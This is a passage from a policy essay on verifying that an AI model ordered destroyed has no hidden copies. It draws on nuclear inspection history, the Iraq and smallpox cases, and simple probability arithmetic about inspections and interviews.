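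Inspectors could interview storage engineers about a destroyed model, asking which sites received copies, who approved each transfer, and what happened to the drives that failed. They would ask several people the same questions separately and compare the answers. The interviews are mainly meant to reveal locations missing from the list, which inspectors can then search in the normal way.

People won't disclose a hidden copy if doing so would ruin them. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, and offering whistleblowers asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. An engineer in a country that had secretly kept a model might need all of these, as well as protection for family members.

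Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. Hidden copies, like a false certificate, are most likely to be exposed when many people know about them. Interviews are much less likely to expose a lone thief, and nobody can report a drive that everyone has forgotten.

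A tip also helps only if inspectors are allowed to act on it. Some treaties let one member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states historically don't use this right when the suspected state has a powerful ally, and they recommend automatic triggers that don't depend on one government accusing another. In an agreement on model destruction, a credible whistleblower report could be such a trigger.

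### Uranium balances and files do not

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking whether states' declarations are complete. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it. To find undeclared sites, the agency relies on tips from intelligence services and its own analysis. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation.

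They also obey a conservation law. Natural uranium is about 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. An enrichment plant divides it into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less, without creating or destroying any. If F is the amount fed in, and the percentages of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste are f, p and w, the amount of product must be

P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

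Suppose a plant's records show that it processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium and left waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235. If the product was 90 per cent uranium-235, the plant must have made about 458 kg of it. A government that declares 430 kg has to explain the other 28 kg, which contains about 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats that amount as roughly enough for one bomb. The inspectors have found this gap in the declaration without knowing where the missing uranium is or whether a hiding place exists.

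South Africa is the best example of this method. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them in secret around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and announced in 1993 that the weapons had existed. No outsider had watched the dismantling. The IAEA went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and calculated how much bomb material the plant could have made. The first calculations didn't match the declaration. After more work, with a lot of help from South African officials, the agency concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the amount declared.

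The calculation is sensitive to small measurement errors. In the example above, if the waste contained 0.31 per cent uranium-235 and not 0.30, the product would come to 447 kg, so 11 kg could go undetected. The IAEA accepted that it could not verify a long-running programme's original inventory with complete confidence. Still, the records gave it an upper limit, and it had the government's cooperation.

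No such limit exists for files. Copying a file uses up none of the original, and a training run takes the same inputs whether the developer ends up with one copy or a thousand. Electricity bills and chip records can show that somebody trained a model, and perhaps that nobody trained a second one, but not how often someone copied the result. South Africa's programme posed a similar problem because it also destroyed technical documents about its weapons. The inspectors could calculate a material balance for the uranium, but no similar calculation could show whether somebody had kept a photocopy of the documents.

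Nobody could use a bomb design without the uranium, so a surviving copy mattered less. The scarce resource for a model is the computing power to run it, which anyone with enough money can buy or rent. The nuclear precedent therefore supports the draft treaties' focus on chips.

### Iraq's declarations and the smallpox vials

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a weapons programme at other sites. Baker describes Iraq as having nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. The inspection system had focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, so governments greatly strengthened it. Baker knows of no major failure since then by the strongest version of the system.

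After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its banned weapons and give them up under supervision. Iraq's first declarations were false, and until 1995 it denied having made biological weapons. But it had also destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present or adequate records, so it couldn't later prove that they no longer existed. In December 2002 it submitted a declaration of around 12,000 pages, which the US government dismissed as incomplete. The United States and its allies invaded three months later, and the American-led search found no stockpiles.

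A developer that wiped its drives on its own initiative before inspectors arrived could end up in Iraq's position, unable to show that it had obeyed the order even though it might have done so fully. A destruction order should therefore tell the developer to freeze its files and wait for witnesses. Iraq's behaviour also looked more suspicious than it was. Harack and colleagues cite research which found that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. An AI developer that keeps inspectors out of a building may likewise be protecting trade secrets rather than hiding copies.

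The smallpox case involved no deception. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them away, and by the mid-1980s only two sites officially held any, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. On 1 July 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned that workers had found six more vials in the storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland. The vials dated from the 1950s, and the workers came across them only because the laboratory was about to move. CDC tests found live virus in two of the six.

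The US government had strong reasons to want its declaration of virus stocks to be right, but it was wrong for more than thirty years. Like a model, a virus sample is small, can sit unnoticed in storage, and can produce unlimited copies once someone takes it out. Far fewer people kept the virus than would keep a commercial AI model, and they had been trained to label it. A model on a forgotten drive might not stay readable for sixty years, since flash memory slowly loses its contents without power, but archive tapes can last for decades.

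### What a clean inspection is worth

These objections lower the chance that a hidden copy exists, and arithmetic shows by how much. Let p be the chance of a hidden copy before the inspection, and d the chance that the inspection would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a copy exists is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have kept a copy (p is 10 per cent) and inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding each one (d is 80 per cent). They would catch 80 of the 100. The other 920 searches would find nothing, but 20 of those developers, or 2.2 per cent, would still have a copy. If the inspectors had no chance of finding a copy, all 1,000 searches would find nothing and 10 per cent of the developers would still have one, so the searches would provide no evidence about who had kept a copy, however many inspectors took part.

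| Chance of a hidden copy beforehand | Chance the search would find it | Chance that remains after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 40% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 16.7% |

The 40 per cent row describes a more realistic case, in which half of the hidden copies are in buildings that inspectors search, where they find 80 per cent, and half are elsewhere, where they find none. The remaining chance of a hidden copy is 6.3 per cent. Even a perfect search of the same buildings would lower it only to 5.3 per cent. Adding interviews to the original search, with a 50 per cent chance of exposing any copy wherever it was, would lower it to 3.2 per cent. After a good search of the declared sites, the next million dollars is probably better spent on interviewing witnesses than on a second search.

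Repeating a search can also give false comfort if the second team visits the same places with the same methods, because it will mostly miss what the first team missed. If two independent inspections each had an 80 per cent chance of finding an undeclared copy and both found nothing, the original 10 per cent chance that one exists would fall to 0.4 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if the inspections shared the same blind spots.

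The authorities could measure part of d by asking a cooperative developer to place harmless test files around its own storage and counting how many the inspectors find. This test would reveal little about how well inspectors search places outside the developer's control. No experiment can measure p, which is a judgement about the developer's motives, honesty and record-keeping. An ally might put p at 1 per cent and a rival at 50. If an inspection with an 80 per cent chance of finding an undeclared copy found nothing, the ally would then put the chance that one exists at 0.2 per cent and the rival at nearly 17.

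### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they discussed inspections on the ground. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept and how much spying it feared, not a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

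Technical experts can estimate what an inspection would probably find, but they can't say whether a 2 per cent chance that a copy survives is low enough, since that depends on what the copy could do and what further searching would require. Harack and colleagues call this a political question and note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. States did not agree to a treaty against chemical weapons until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. But they accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

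For a domestic order, a judge or regulator would decide and could set the standard in the order itself. No one has that authority between states, so each government would decide for itself whether to believe the other, and it could change its mind after an election. An international inspectorate could publish its findings, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments would find those harder to dismiss as politically motivated than a rival's. But the inspectorate couldn't make a government act on them.

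The parties could at least agree on a standard before the search begins, while neither knows which side it will favour. They might specify the size of file that inspectors must be able to find, how reliably they must find it in tests, and the places they may enter. They would also need a procedure for ambiguous results. Cankaya points out that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a faulty chip or a software error, and cites the intelligence failures over Iraq as a warning against escalating on such evidence.

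A fixed standard also makes it harder to raise the requirements later. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable evasion as proof that it is unverifiable, and then demand more access. More access exposes more secrets, so the inspected side resists, and its resistance creates new doubt. With a destroyed model, opponents can always ask about another building. "We will not prove the negative," Daley writes, and recommends trying to detect serious cheating early enough to respond. That goal is reasonable for a training run that takes months, but a hidden copy can be ready to use within minutes after someone loads it onto a server.
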